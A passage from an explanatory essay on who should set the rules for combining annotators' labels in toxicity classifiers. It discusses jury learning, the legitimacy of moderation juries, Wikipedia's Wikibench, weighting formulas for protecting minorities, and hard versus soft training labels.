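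The remaining 16 moderators chose juries that differed sharply from the dataset's annotators, 74% of whom were White. Their juries had 2.9 times the share of non-White people, or about three quarters of the seats. They also had 31.5 times the share of non-binary people, who can have made up no more than about 3% of the original annotators. This left both women and men with smaller shares than in the dataset. Thirteen moderators said they aimed for diversity, fairness or equal representation, and ten gave priority to groups that the sample comments targeted.

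The form probably influenced these choices. It listed seven options for race, and the average jury included 5.7 of them. A moderator who tries to represent every listed option equally will choose a different jury from a form with three categories than from one with fifteen. An assembly that votes on seats would first have to agree on which categories to list.

On average, the new juries classified 13.6% of comments differently from a standard model trained on combined labels. As one would expect, these comments were more contested. Two randomly chosen annotators disagreed about them 46.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for the other comments.

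It isn't clear how much of the 13.6% comes from the choice of jurors. The standard model and the jury model are different systems, so they would disagree on some comments even if the jury had the same make-up as the dataset. They would tend to disagree on divisive comments, which score close to the cutoff. A cleaner test would compare the moderators' juries with a jury-learning model that used the dataset's proportions. The study also didn't ask any real community whether it preferred the new decisions.

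Each moderator worked alone, so the study produced 16 juries but no method for choosing among them. Gordon and colleagues describe a fictional collective version, in which the founder of a news-sharing site invites members to try different juries and agree on one. The members choose a conditional jury, with four seats that go to the group most concerned by each news category. The scenario does not cover disagreement among members.

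### How well group membership predicts answers

Reserving a jury seat for a group makes sense only if membership helps predict how a person will answer. Gordon and colleagues' results suggest that it helps a little. The standard model's predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.90 points on the five-step scale. Adding group membership reduced the error to 0.81, and adding each annotator's identity reduced it further to 0.61. Group membership therefore accounted for less than a third of the total improvement.

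Jury learning dates from 2022 and used a language model that is now very old, but later research hasn't shown conclusively that demographics predict annotators' judgements. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) reviews conflicting findings. One study found systematic differences by age, gender, race and education in how people judged offensiveness and politeness. But an analysis of eight datasets found that these attributes explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators, and another project got no significant gain from adding them to its model.

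Annotators' demographics seem to matter most when the content concerns those demographics. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) gives the example of LGBTQ annotators and homophobic posts. This supports conditional juries, whose makeup depends on the content, more than fixed ones. For a rude comment about someone's driving, reserving six seats for women may do little except change which individuals vote.

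A person's own past answers may be a better guide than demographics. *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations* (2026) cites work from 2021 in which using even a few of someone's labels on highly controversial texts significantly outperformed a general model. Belay and colleagues ignore demographics and cluster annotators by how often each pair agrees. For one Nigerian Pidgin dataset, this split eleven annotators into clusters of three, three and five. Each cluster gets its own label, so a member of demographic group A who usually agrees with group B would count with group B. The method needs only anonymous ID numbers to identify annotators, and across 40 datasets in 18 languages it classified texts better than training on the majority vote or modelling every annotator separately.

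However, Belay and colleagues scored every method against majority-vote labels. Their clusters are better at predicting what the majority said, which doesn't show that they treat minorities better. Clusters would also be difficult to govern in public because they are patterns of agreement with no name or spokesperson, whereas people can argue about how many seats women or Muslims should have.

### Whether people accept a jury's verdict

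The main paper on jury learning reports only the moderators' results and puts a replication with everyday users and survey questions about legitimacy in a supplement. Other researchers have studied the legitimacy of juries of real people, but these juries rule on individual posts, so the findings apply only by analogy to choosing who sits on a jury.

Fan and Zhang (2020), in *Digital Juries*, had 82 people decide moderation cases in groups of six. Some voted without seeing each other's views, while others first talked in a chatroom for at least four minutes. They rated both kinds of jury above a platform's usual process for legitimacy, trust, equality, fairness and care, though not for efficacy. Participants disagreed about whether a jury's decision should bind the platform or only advise it.

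*Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues, 2022) got a less encouraging result for juries. The researchers showed 93 American Facebook users decisions about posts that people disagreed on, and said that each decision came from paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. The decisions had actually been assigned at random. Expert panels scored 1.7 points higher than juries on a legitimacy scale with a 20-point range, and juries did no better than algorithms or contractors, although the researchers had expected juries to score highest. Three in ten participants worried that jurors would impose their own views.

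One difference between the two studies is who gave the ratings. Fan and Zhang asked people who had just served on a jury, while Pan and colleagues asked people who had only read a short description of one. In *Effects of Digital Jury Moderation on the Polarization of Social Media Users*, users who moderated also found the system just and legitimate. If taking part persuades people, that effect is limited to the twelve members of a twelve-person jury and is absent when the jury is simulated.

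In Pan and colleagues' study, whether participants agreed with the decision changed the score by up to 7.4 points, far more than who had made it. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) therefore asked 3,000 Americans to suppose that they disagreed with the decision, and then to rate different bodies that might label posts as harmfully misleading. Specialists in the subject scored 4.17 out of 7. A nationally representative jury of three untrained people scored about 0.7 points lower than the specialists, three users of the platform about 1 point lower, and an algorithm 1.2 points lower. The head of the company and a coin flip both scored 1.4 points lower.

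Better design greatly improved lay juries. A nationally representative jury scored 4.21, level with the specialists, when it had 30 members who passed a test of news knowledge and discussed the case. Increasing the jury from 30 members to 3,000 made no further difference. Republicans preferred the best lay juries to the best expert panels, while Democrats preferred the experts.

The low score of company heads is an argument for having a public body allot the seats instead, and the high score of large, informed lay juries is some reason to think people would accept an assembly in that role. It's harder to say whether people would see the simulated jury that carries out the assembly's decision as a representative jury or as an algorithm. The simulated jury lacks discussion, which was one of the features that raised the scores of real juries.

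Real juries could be inconsistent, since an early remark might send two groups in opposite directions on the same case. Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021), in *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, tested this by changing the pseudonyms jurors saw, so that a group could meet again without realising it. The juries were about as consistent as individuals, but this is not entirely reassuring because the consistency came partly from discussion polarising them.

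### Labels that Wikipedia editors settle themselves

Editors of English Wikipedia have gone beyond rating juries in a survey and decided labels themselves. Wikipedia uses classifiers to flag edits that damage articles, and an older labelling tool gave each example to a single volunteer. Kuo, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe a replacement, *Wikibench*, that stores every editor's own label together with a shared "primary label". The first label submitted becomes the primary one, but any editor can change it, and disputes go to a discussion page. The tool never sets the primary label by majority vote, in keeping with Wikipedia's principle that "polling is not a substitute for discussion".

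Twelve editors used it for a week and labelled 757 edits. One editor in Italy saw nothing wrong with adding a photo of a Southeast Asian coffee product until an editor in Singapore pointed out that the company's logo made it a copyright violation. A majority vote could easily have overridden that objection. Giving Singaporean editors more seats would have prevented that only if someone had known in advance to do so.

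The editors also changed the rules without being asked. After arguing over whether excessive links "damage" an article, they rewrote the definition of damage so that an edit that makes an article neither better nor worse counts as "not damaging". This default settles borderline cases much as the tie-break in AfriHate did, but it came from people who review such edits every day. The editors also removed edits that only administrators could see, and added a statement that the dataset was not a representative sample and should not be used for other purposes on Wikipedia without a strong consensus.

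Of the examples in this section, this one comes closest to a community setting a label aggregation rule. The researchers had already built the tool around discussion, so the editors chose only part of the rule. The editors were volunteers with experience of patrolling edits rather than a cross-section of the public, and nobody represented Wikipedia's readers or the people its articles describe. One editor worried that if everyone could see who had given which label, newcomers would follow the "big guys".

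To check the labels, Kuo and colleagues took 33 edits that had different labels in Wikibench and the older tool, and asked five other editors to decide the correct labels through ordinary Wikipedia discussion. Their decisions matched Wikibench's labels more often than the older tool's. The comparison somewhat favours Wikibench, whose labels also came from discussion, but discussion is a reasonable standard because Wikipedia makes most of its decisions that way.

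The editors' labels also changed which classifier looked better. The Wikimedia Foundation had developed a new model to replace an older one called ORES, and found the new model better in almost all scenarios when it tested both against records of which edits people had undone. When tested against the editors' labels, ORES did better, ranking a random damaging edit above a random harmless one 84% of the time, compared with 79% for the new model. Editors undo each other's work for many reasons besides damage, so the records were a poor substitute for asking editors which edits were damaging.

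A community could feasibly discuss 757 edits, but probably not 107,620 comments. It could still have a good deal of influence by settling a few hundred test cases through discussion and letting developers train models however they like, provided that performance on those cases determines which model is used. The people who settle the test cases would need the same scrutiny as any other jury.

### Seats that nobody can fill

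An assembly may ask for jurors who aren't in the dataset. The jury-learning interface blocks the selection of any group with too few annotators and prompts the developer to collect more data. Gordon and colleagues had 17,280 annotators but still had to drop about 4% of the moderators' seat descriptions, because they called for more people with some combination of attributes than the dataset contained.

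Other datasets omit whole attributes. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotations vary, lists the characteristics available in four datasets. All four cover gender and age, and three cover race, but only one covers trans status and only one covers country. An assembly that wanted seats for trans people could fill them from only one of the four datasets. The authority to allocate seats is therefore of little use unless the assembly can also commission and pay for new annotation.

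A less visible risk is that the model misrepresents small groups. It fills gaps using data from similar annotators, and Gordon and colleagues warn that it can rely on that data too heavily, so that a predicted juror from a small group gives the answers of a larger one. Their checks are fairly reassuring for the groups they measured. The average error was 0.65 points for Black annotators and 0.60 for White annotators, compared with 1.12 and 0.87 for the standard model. Those figures don't show how accurate the model is for groups with only a handful of annotators.

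Seats can also falsely suggest that a group's members all agree. Gordon and colleagues guard against this by modelling individuals and showing where each juror falls within the range of their group's opinions. But the verdict still comes from the median jury. If a quarter of group B thinks a reclaimed slur is harmless, most of the jurors in group B's seats will disagree with them, and giving the group more seats leaves that quarter worse off. An assembly could reserve some seats for people who use the word themselves, but only if the annotators had been asked whether they do.

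### Privacy and blame

The more precisely an assembly describes its jurors, the more personal information the system needs. Sexual orientation, for example, may be the attribute that matters for a comment, but many people keep it private. The jury-learning interface shows each juror's background next to all the labels they gave, which might let an acquaintance recognise them. Gordon and colleagues recommend warning annotators that others may be able to recover their attributes, and suggest future work on differential privacy, which adds noise to hide individuals. Noise hides people best in large groups, so it would probably do the most damage to the small groups that the seats are meant to help.

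Using models of people as jurors also raises a question of consent. Someone who rated 20 comments for a small payment may have a model of their opinions used to cast votes on thousands of comments they never saw, and they can't explain those votes, change them or leave the jury.

Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a platform could use a jury to avoid taking a position and to escape blame for its decisions. Coyne's warning about advisers who take the blame for outputs they couldn't prevent applies even more strongly here, because these jurors don't know they are serving. A developer could also pack the jury by leaving out a group that would object or by seating people with racist views, and the resulting numbers would look just as official.

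Their main remedy is for organisations to publish the composition of their juries and let anyone try alternatives in a public version of the tool. They compare this to the Batson challenge, in which a party to an American court case objects that the other side removed jurors for a reason the law forbids. They also say the organisation remains responsible for whatever its classifier does.

Publishing how the seats are allotted would expose a packed jury, but not everything a platform controls. Gordon and colleagues leave open who chooses the jury, which comments go to it, when a new one is needed, and how much weight its verdict gets relative to a moderator's opinion or another algorithm. If an assembly allots the seats but the platform decides which comments the jury sees, the platform can withhold the cases it cares about most.

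## Choosing how much a minority's objection counts

A public body might want to protect a small group more than jury seats can, for example with a rule that lets the group's united objection decide the label. Or it might decide that every annotator should count equally. Either way, it has to choose a formula, and its weights, for combining the groups' answers.

### Adding, multiplying and putting the worst-off first

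Economists and philosophers have long studied a similar problem, in which each option brings different benefits to different groups. Let *u* be the benefit an option brings to a group and *w* the group's weight, such as its share of the population. Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, describe three ways to score an option:

- The weighted sum multiplies each group's benefit by its weight and adds the results: w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + w₃u₃.
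- The Nash product raises each group's benefit to the power of its weight and multiplies the results: u₁^w₁ × u₂^w₂ × u₃^w₃.
- The worst-off rule takes the smallest benefit that any group gets.

Majority vote and jury learning both belong to the sum family. If three groups are the same size, the weights don't affect the ranking and can be left out:

| Option | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Sum | Product | Smallest benefit |
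|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 101 | 101 | 203 | 10,201 | 1 |
| Y | 51 | 51 | 51 | 153 | 132,651 | 51 |

The sum favours option X, while the product and the worst-off rule favour option Y. If group 1's benefit under option X rose from 1 to 50, the product would also favour X, with a score of 510,050. The worst-off rule would still favour Y, which would give two groups 50 less each than X so that the third could gain 1.

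The three rules are points on a single scale of aversion to inequality, with the sum at 0, the product at 1 and the worst-off rule at infinity. In principle, an assembly could choose any number on this scale. *k-Approval Veto* (2025) studies a similar scale for elections in which voters rank the candidates. That scale runs from the best possible guarantee for the majority to the best possible guarantee for minorities, with protection for minorities increasing gradually in between.

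The sum is also sensitive to how strongly each group says it feels. If group 1 overstates its benefits tenfold, reporting 10 and 510, the sum switches to option Y, by 612 to 212. A plain sum can therefore favour a minority whose members care intensely, a problem philosophers call fanaticism. The exaggeration doesn't change which option the product favours, because both options' scores grow tenfold.

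However, the product depends on the baseline. If every group started with 100 and the figures included that amount, option X would win by 4,080,501 to 3,442,951, although nobody's gains had changed. In bargaining theory, the baseline is what each group gets if there is no agreement. For content moderation, someone would have to choose the baseline, and a platform that leaves comments up by default has a different one from a platform that holds them for review.

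### What the formulas do to a label

The share of a group that agrees with a label can substitute for a benefit in dollars, which labels don't have. Some public consultations already multiply the groups' rates of agreement together to get a score called group-aware consensus.

Suppose a share *a* of group A and a share *b* of group B call a comment toxic, and the groups have equal weight. Under the product rule, "toxic" scores *a* × *b* and "not toxic" scores (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*). Multiplying out shows that "toxic" wins exactly when *a* + *b* is greater than 1, which is when the average share is above half. The worst-off rule gives the same answer. An assembly's choice among the three rules therefore makes no difference for a yes-or-no label and two equally weighted groups.

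The sum and the product can give different results when the weights are unequal. In the ten-annotator example, one in seven members of group A called the comment toxic. The table gives the share of group B that would also have to call it toxic for the comment to get that label.

| Weight of group B | Weighted sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | more than 86% | more than 86% |
| 30% (its share of the annotators) | impossible | more than 98.5% |
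| 10% (its share of the population) | impossible | all but about one in ten million |

The product gives group B a veto when all its members choose "toxic", because "not toxic" then scores zero. At low weights, almost any dissent within the group removes the veto. The group would be better protected if the developer hired fewer of its members, since three annotators will often be unanimous but 300 hardly ever will. Developers could soften the effect by adding a small constant to every share, but whoever chose the constant would decide how strong the veto is.

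In real data, the choice between the sum and the product may seldom matter. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to a dataset of judgments about everyday behaviour by people from different demographic groups, and the rules gave different results in 3 of 291 cases. In one of these, which compared people aged 10 to 20 with people aged 20 to 30, the sum gave "It's okay" for "children doing risky things" and the product gave "It's bad". The results differed in 0.7% of comparisons based on a survey about whom self-driving cars should save, but in 15% of cases in a dataset of values for and against various actions. These figures are rough and depend heavily on how one turns opinions into numbers. Moore and colleagues also cite a project that used all three rules to train a model to write statements on which a divided group could agree, and found little difference between them.

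### Which compromise people prefer

Moore and colleagues tested which rule picks the outcomes people prefer, without describing the rules to them. Participants imagined that their local health department wanted feedback on three proposals affecting three groups of 33 people. One proposal might cut the cost of a medical visit by $51 for every group, and another by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others. Participants had to pick the "best compromise". Other versions concerned waiting times, travel times and years of life.

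Each participant answered four of these questions. The four conditions, with 102 people in each, differed in the charts shown alongside the numbers. One condition showed an area chart, in which the option with the highest sum covered the most space. Another showed a volume chart, in which each option was a three-dimensional box and the option with the highest product was the largest. A third condition showed both charts, and the fourth showed neither.

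| Charts | Chose the product's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the sum's option when the rules disagreed | Chose the best option when the rules agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) | 97 of 132 (73%) |
| Volume | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) | 85 of 132 (64%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) | 100 of 132 (76%) |
| None | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) | 56 of 132 (42%) |

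People strongly preferred the product's option, and the charts don't seem to have caused that preference. Support for the product was highest among people who saw the area chart, even though that chart should have favoured the sum.

The last column is less encouraging. When both rules favoured the same option, only 42% of people without a chart chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing. When the rules disagreed, they chose the product rule's option more than 42% of the time, which is odd if they were weighing up the numbers.

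This is probably because the questions about disagreement were easier. Every benefit in the main experiment was 1, 51 or 101. With those values and equal groups, the sum and the product have different outright winners only when one option gives everyone 51 and another gives two groups 101 and the third group 1. Participants could therefore pick the option with the higher product just by choosing the equal split, or by avoiding the option that left one group with almost nothing.

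Two further results suggest that this explanation is incomplete. Moore and colleagues repeated the test with random values from 1 to 101, where exactly equal splits are rare, and found the same trend. People also strongly preferred the product to the worst-off rule when the two disagreed. They seem to dislike leaving a group with almost nothing, but not enough to ignore how everyone else does.

This experiment differs greatly from an assembly on labels. The participants were American online workers, and only 646 of the 3,239 who took the entry test answered all its chart-reading questions correctly. They judged the benefits of health policies rather than the harms of comments. Most importantly, the three groups were always the same size, so the experiment had no minority. It gives some reason to think people want a compromise that leaves no group out, but it didn't measure how much they think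 a group making up a tenth of the population should count.

### Weights that stakeholders chose

In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Lee, Kusbit and colleagues describe asking people to choose weights for a real organisation, the Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue. Its volunteers drive surplus food from shops and canteens to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. The charity's dispatchers often chose recipients for convenience, and a fifth of the recipient organisations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, but sending more food to needier places could mean longer drives for volunteers.

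Over a year, staff, volunteers, food donors and employees of recipient organisations built 23 models of their own views. Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients, and software estimated from these choices how much that person cared about factors such as travel time and poverty. Fifteen participants also wrote a scoring rule by hand and kept whichever version represented them better.

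When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and the Borda rule combines the rankings. With *m* options, a voter's first choice gets *m* − 1 points, the second gets *m* − 2, and so on down to 0 for the last. If one voter ranks three options a, b, c and another ranks them b, c, a, then a gets 2 points, b gets 3 and c gets 1, so b wins. The Borda rule tends to reward options that many voters rank fairly high.

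Lee and colleagues then asked participants whether every group's opinion should count equally. All but one said the weights should depend on people's roles, so the researchers averaged the proposed weights. They split each group's votes evenly among its members' models.

| Group | Models | Share of the votes | Share per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity staff | 3 | 46% | 15.3% |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24% | 3.0% |
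| Volunteers | 6 | 19% | 3.2% |
| Donors | 6 | 11% | 1.8% |

If each model's vote had counted equally, staff would have had 13% of the votes and recipient organisations 35%. The chosen weights therefore moved influence towards the people who already ran the service. Participants reasoned that staff manage the operation and know the whole system best. Nearly everyone, including donors, gave donors the lowest or joint-lowest weight, because donors aren't involved once the food leaves their doors.

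The people who eat the food had no model. The researchers left them out partly because they usually don't see how the service works and the charity didn't have their contact details. Employees of the recipient organisations represented them. All but one of the participants were white.

When Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations, it still spread food more evenly than the dispatchers had and sent more of it to poorer areas, without longer drives. They compared it only with the dispatchers and with random allocation, so the results don't show what difference the weights made. All the participants said that the charity's openness to different groups made the algorithm seem fairer. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after learning that its staff cared less than she did about poverty and access to food.

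*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?*, which looks at algorithms that assign students to schools, argues that participation based on individual preferences may hold back social and distributive justice. The food charity shows how this could happen, since a weight can only increase the influence of people who take part, and participants may give the most influence to those who already have it.

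*Komitee Equal Shares* (2025) describes a way to allocate a public budget that divides part of the money equally among voters and the rest among values, such as particular kinds of impact, using weights that citizens help set. A label rule could divide weight in a similar way. If half the weight in the ten-annotator example were divided equally among individuals and half equally between the two groups, the toxic share would be 49%, between the 40% and 57% that the two rules give separately.

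### Grounds for extra weight

People usually argue for giving a minority extra weight because of its exposure to harm, its knowledge or its past exclusion, and each reason supports a different rule.

The argument from harm is that people with more at stake should have more say. Grüner, Engelmann and colleagues (2020) give a formula for this in *Minority Protection in Voting Mechanisms*. Suppose *n* people vote on a change that would bring an average gain of *G* to those who benefit and an average loss of *L* to those who don't. To maximise the expected total benefit, the change should need *n* × *L* ÷ (*L* + *G*) votes, rounded up. If people who object to an abusive comment would each gain four times as much from its removal as everyone else would each lose, two votes out of ten should be enough to remove it. This formula resembles the earlier cutoff for weighing two kinds of error, but it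 compares the stakes of two groups of people.

This formula lowers the number of objections needed for a "toxic" label, whoever makes them, so it doesn't give any group extra weight. *Collective Choice Theory in Collaborative Computing* restates Kenneth May's 1952 theorem that, for a choice between two options, simple majority rule follows from treating the voters alike, treating the options alike and always responding to a change in the votes. A lower threshold for "toxic" gives up equal treatment of the options, whereas extra weight for group B gives up equal treatment of the voters.

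With a lower threshold, nobody has to decide who belongs to which group, but careless answers are more likely to affect the result. Suppose each annotator independently mislabels an innocent comment as toxic 10% of the time. A rule that accepts any three objections out of ten would wrongly flag about 7% of innocent comments. A rule that requires all three annotators from group B to object would wrongly flag only 0.1%, but it would not protect a group that its designers failed to name.

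The argument from knowledge is that some people understand a comment better, for instance because they know what a coded insult means. If there is a right answer and annotators judge independently, an annotator who is right a proportion *p* of the time should get a weight of ln(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)). Someone who is right 90% of the time then counts about five times as much as someone who is right 60% of the time. If group B's annotators were right 90% of the time and group A's 60%, the three annotators from group B would easily outvote the six who disagreed with them.

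But this argument favours whoever knows most, and that isn't always a minority. At the food charity, it favoured the staff. The argument also depends on someone measuring accuracy against a trusted answer, which is hardest to find for the comments that people disagree about most. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests the Borda rule as one way to govern AI systems built from many people's components, and mentions that decisions could be weighted by contribution. That could also favour people who already have the resources to contribute.

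Past exclusion is mainly an argument for better recruitment. If earlier projects hired few annotators from group B, developers can hire more of them or weight the group's labels up to its share of the population. Giving the group more weight than that as compensation needs a further argument, and past exclusion is no guide to how large the extra weight should be or when it should end.

Supporters of equal votes can object that giving one group extra weight makes everyone else's judgement count for less. This objection is weaker for annotators than for members of an assembly, who share power over a decision. A more practical objection is that group weights can fail to have the intended effect, because members of the group disagree among themselves and, as *ModelCitizens* found, sometimes see less toxicity than outsiders do.

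On balance, the case for giving a minority group's objections extra weight is strongest for comments about that group, because its members plausibly have more at stake and may understand more. The case is weak for extra weight across a whole dataset, where many comments have nothing to do with the group.

### Whether a majority would protect a minority

An assembly that mirrors the population will contain far more people from group A than from group B. Members from group A might still agree to limit their own side's power, since people don't always treat a majority as decisive. In an experiment reported in *Experimental Assessment of Aggregation Principles in Argumentation-enabled Collective Intelligence* (2016), participants were less willing to let the most popular view win when the decision would harm an individual, or when the vote was 6 to 4 rather than 9 to 1. The comment labeled by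 the ten annotators meets both conditions, since it split them 6 to 4 and might harm group B.

Grüner and colleagues tested whether people also choose suitable rules. They told 130 participants in Nuremberg how much members of a group of five could gain or lose from a change, and asked how many votes the change should need to pass. Participants chose before they knew whether they would gain or lose. In one of the 21 cases, each member had a two-thirds chance of gaining €1.50 and a one-third chance of losing €4. The best threshold is four votes, because if two people lose €4 each, their losses outweigh the €4.50 the other three gain.

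Participants adjusted their thresholds in the right direction, but not far enough. They chose the best rule 34% of the time, and gave the minority too little protection 23% of the time and too much 27% of the time. In the other 16% of choices they protected the wrong side, and these mistakes caused about three-fifths of the total loss. If everyone had voted according to their own interests, the chosen rules would have produced 63% of the achievable benefit, only slightly more than the 59% from always using simple majority.

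In a revised version of the paper, Engelmann, Grüner and colleagues (2023) report no significant bias towards too much or too little protection, or towards majority rule. A small group of participants caused much of the loss. This is fairly good news for assemblies, because combining many people's proposals can cancel out individual mistakes. The median choice was correct when the best threshold was two, three or four votes, and one vote too moderate when it was one or five. An assembly that adopted its median member's proposal might therefore do considerably better than a typical member.

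Participants also wanted more protection against losses when losses were more likely, which was a mistake because the best threshold depends only on the size of the gains and losses. An assembly choosing a rule for labels might likewise protect people well against common insults but too little against rarer ones that hurt just as much. Its members would also lack the exact figures that participants had, because nobody can measure in euros how much a slur harms the person it targets.

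The biggest difference is that assembly members know which group they belong to. Participants in the Nuremberg experiment chose without knowing how the rule would affect them, a condition the philosopher John Rawls called a veil of ignorance. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when people know their own position. Participants harvested trees in a virtual game in which some positions were much better than others, and chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or maximise the total harvest.

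In the first four of five studies, people who didn't know their position were significantly more likely to choose the principle that helped the worst-off. In a study with 890 participants, the odds were 2.6 times as high. When the researchers gave participants new positions in which that principle would no longer help them, 66% of those who had chosen it without knowing their position kept it, compared with 30% of those who had known. The effect on the initial choice was not significant in the fifth study, which called the options "Principle A" and "Principle B" instead of describing them in words. The researchers told PsyPost that the results might differ for other uses of AI and in other cultures (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023).

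Experiments by Hoffmann and Renes also found strong indications that people's preferences between decision rules depend on what they personally expect to gain. However, Grüner and colleagues mention earlier work in which some people chose rules that went against their own interests because those rules were better for the group.

Evidence from real politics is more worrying. In *Does Direct Democracy Hurt Immigrant Minorities?*, Hainmueller and Hangartner (2012) studied about 1,400 Swiss municipalities, where residents had typically decided immigrants' citizenship applications by referendum. After court rulings forced municipalities to hand these decisions to elected councils, naturalisation rates rose by about 60%. Hainmueller and Hangartner point out that voters could reject a qualified applicant arbitrarily without facing consequences, whereas councillors had to justify a rejection formally.

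These votes decided individual cases rather than general rules, and the applicants could not take part, whereas members of group B would have some seats in an assembly. But the Swiss case suggests that an assembly should have to publish its reasons for the weight it chooses, rather than set it by secret ballot without explanation.

An assembly could also recreate part of the veil. Its members could first decide how much more a serious harm to a few people should count than a minor inconvenience to many, using examples that don't name the groups. A body that must give reasons, such as a regulator, could then decide which groups and comments involve that kind of harm. Members of group A might guess which groups the examples referred to, but they would have to defend a general principle before they knew every case it would cover.

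## Choosing between a single label and a spread of labels

The label "toxic" gets 40% of the vote on the comment if each of the ten annotators counts equally, and 57% if each group does. Whichever weighting an assembly chooses, someone still has to decide whether the model should learn that percentage or only the majority label.

### What each target teaches a model

Let *p* be a classifier's score for a comment, between 0 and 1. During training, a loss function measures how badly *p* fits the target, and the software adjusts the model to reduce the total loss. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy loss. If the target is *q*, the loss is

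−*q* × ln(*p*) − (1 − *q*) × ln(1 − *p*).

With the hard label "not toxic", *q* is 0 and the loss is −ln(1 − *p*), which keeps falling as *p* approaches 0. With the soft label, *q* is 0.4, and the slope of the loss, (*p* − *q*) ÷ (*p* × (1 − *p*)), is zero only where *p* equals *q*, so the loss is lowest when the output *p* is 0.4.

| Model's output | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
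|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.85 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.60 | 0.92 | 0.75 |

Because a model learns from many comments at once, it can learn how much people disagree even from hard labels. Suppose 40% of people would call each comment in a large set of similar comments toxic. If a single annotator labels each one, about 40% of the labels will be "toxic" and the model will learn to output about 0.40. If three annotators vote on each comment, it will learn about 0.35, and with eleven about 0.25, because the minority view wins less often in a larger vote. Voting is the main reason the disagreement is lost, and a developer who pays for more annotators but stores only the winning label loses more of it.

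A soft label avoids this, but it still doesn't record who objected. That is one reason jury learning predicts each juror's label instead of a plain distribution. Developers who store every annotator's answer can compute either a single label or a soft label later.

There is also more than one way to make a soft label. *SCRum-9* (Li, Vasilakes and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of replies to rumours in nine languages. Annotators chose a label, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and gave a second choice if their confidence was 3 or lower. The paper provides eight methods for turning these answers into targets, three hard and five soft. Suppose the four annotators who called the comment toxic were fully confident and the other six were only half as confident. Weighting by confidence would raise the toxic share from 40% to 57% and change the hard label to toxic.

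One of the five soft methods, Dawid-Skene, estimates the probability that each possible label is the true one. An assembly would therefore need to know whether "40% toxic" means that four in ten people object to the comment or that there is a 40% chance that its one true label is "toxic".

### How many objectors should be enough

With a soft label, the value choice moves to the decision threshold. A comment with a score of 0.40 stays up if the threshold is 0.5 and comes down if it is 0.35. This makes the choice easier to revise, because changing the threshold doesn't require collecting new labels or retraining the model.

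Lay people can discuss this choice without knowing about loss functions. They can be asked how many of ten readers should have to object to a comment before it is acted on. A threshold of 0.35 means four objections. The number can also depend on the action, so an assembly might want three objections for a warning label, five for removal and eight for suspending an account. A single label can't support these graded responses.

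The ten annotators are only a sample, though. If 40% of the whole pool would object to a comment, a random ten will include fewer than four objectors 38% of the time, and a rule that requires four will miss the comment. A model trained on many similar comments can partly correct for this sampling error if it accurately predicts the share of the pool that would object.

### How well models predict the spread

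Learning with Disagreements, a series of research competitions, tests this. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) reports on the third edition, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. One task was to predict the share of annotators who gave each answer, and the other was to predict each annotator's answer. The four datasets cover irony, sarcasm, paraphrases and whether one statement follows from another, so the results apply to toxicity only by analogy.

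Earlier editions scored the predicted shares by cross-entropy, which has some counterintuitive properties. In the table above, for example, a perfect prediction for the 40% comment has a loss of 0.67, while a prediction of 0.10 for a comment that everyone calls harmless has a loss of only 0.11. For yes-or-no labels, the 2025 edition used the Manhattan distance, which adds up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. Predicting 30% toxic and 70% not toxic for the example comment would score 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, and a perfect prediction would score 0. For rating scales, the organisers used the Wasserstein distance, which also accounts for how far apart the ratings are. If everyone gives a reply the lowest of six sarcasm ratings, predicting the second-lowest scores 1 and predicting the highest scores 5.

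The best score on the irony dataset was 0.422, meaning the predicted share was off by about 21 percentage points on average. Predicting the same distribution for every item gave an average error of 26 points. Some of this error is unavoidable, because about five people rated each item and one changed answer moves the share by about 20 points. Even so, an assembly choosing between thresholds of 0.35 and 0.40 would be debating a difference much smaller than the typical error.

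These distances also don't reflect what the platform does with the score. Predictions of 0.30 and 0.50 are equally far from 0.40, but with a threshold of 0.35 the platform leaves the comment up in the first case and removes it in the second. A public body that sets a threshold should also ask for a count of the wrong decisions at that threshold.

The three best overall systems predicted each annotator's answers and then combined them into a share. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-place system, which showed a language model examples of each annotator's past answers. Developers can apparently estimate how many annotators disagreed without losing information about who did. The winning team found that past answers helped a great deal and demographics hardly at all, but another team found that nationality and ethnicity improved a smaller model.

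However, the competition tested only annotators whose earlier answers the systems had seen. On the irony dataset, which had 506 annotators, only one team predicted individual answers significantly better than always guessing the most common answer.

### Wikipedia editors and the damage threshold

The best evidence on people discussing thresholds comes from ORES, the older Wikipedia classifier that scores how likely an edit is to be damaging. Volunteers use it to build tools, some of which list suspicious edits for a person to review while others undo edits automatically. Each tool needs a threshold. *PreCall* (2019) notes that these volunteers often taught themselves to program and lack expertise in machine learning.

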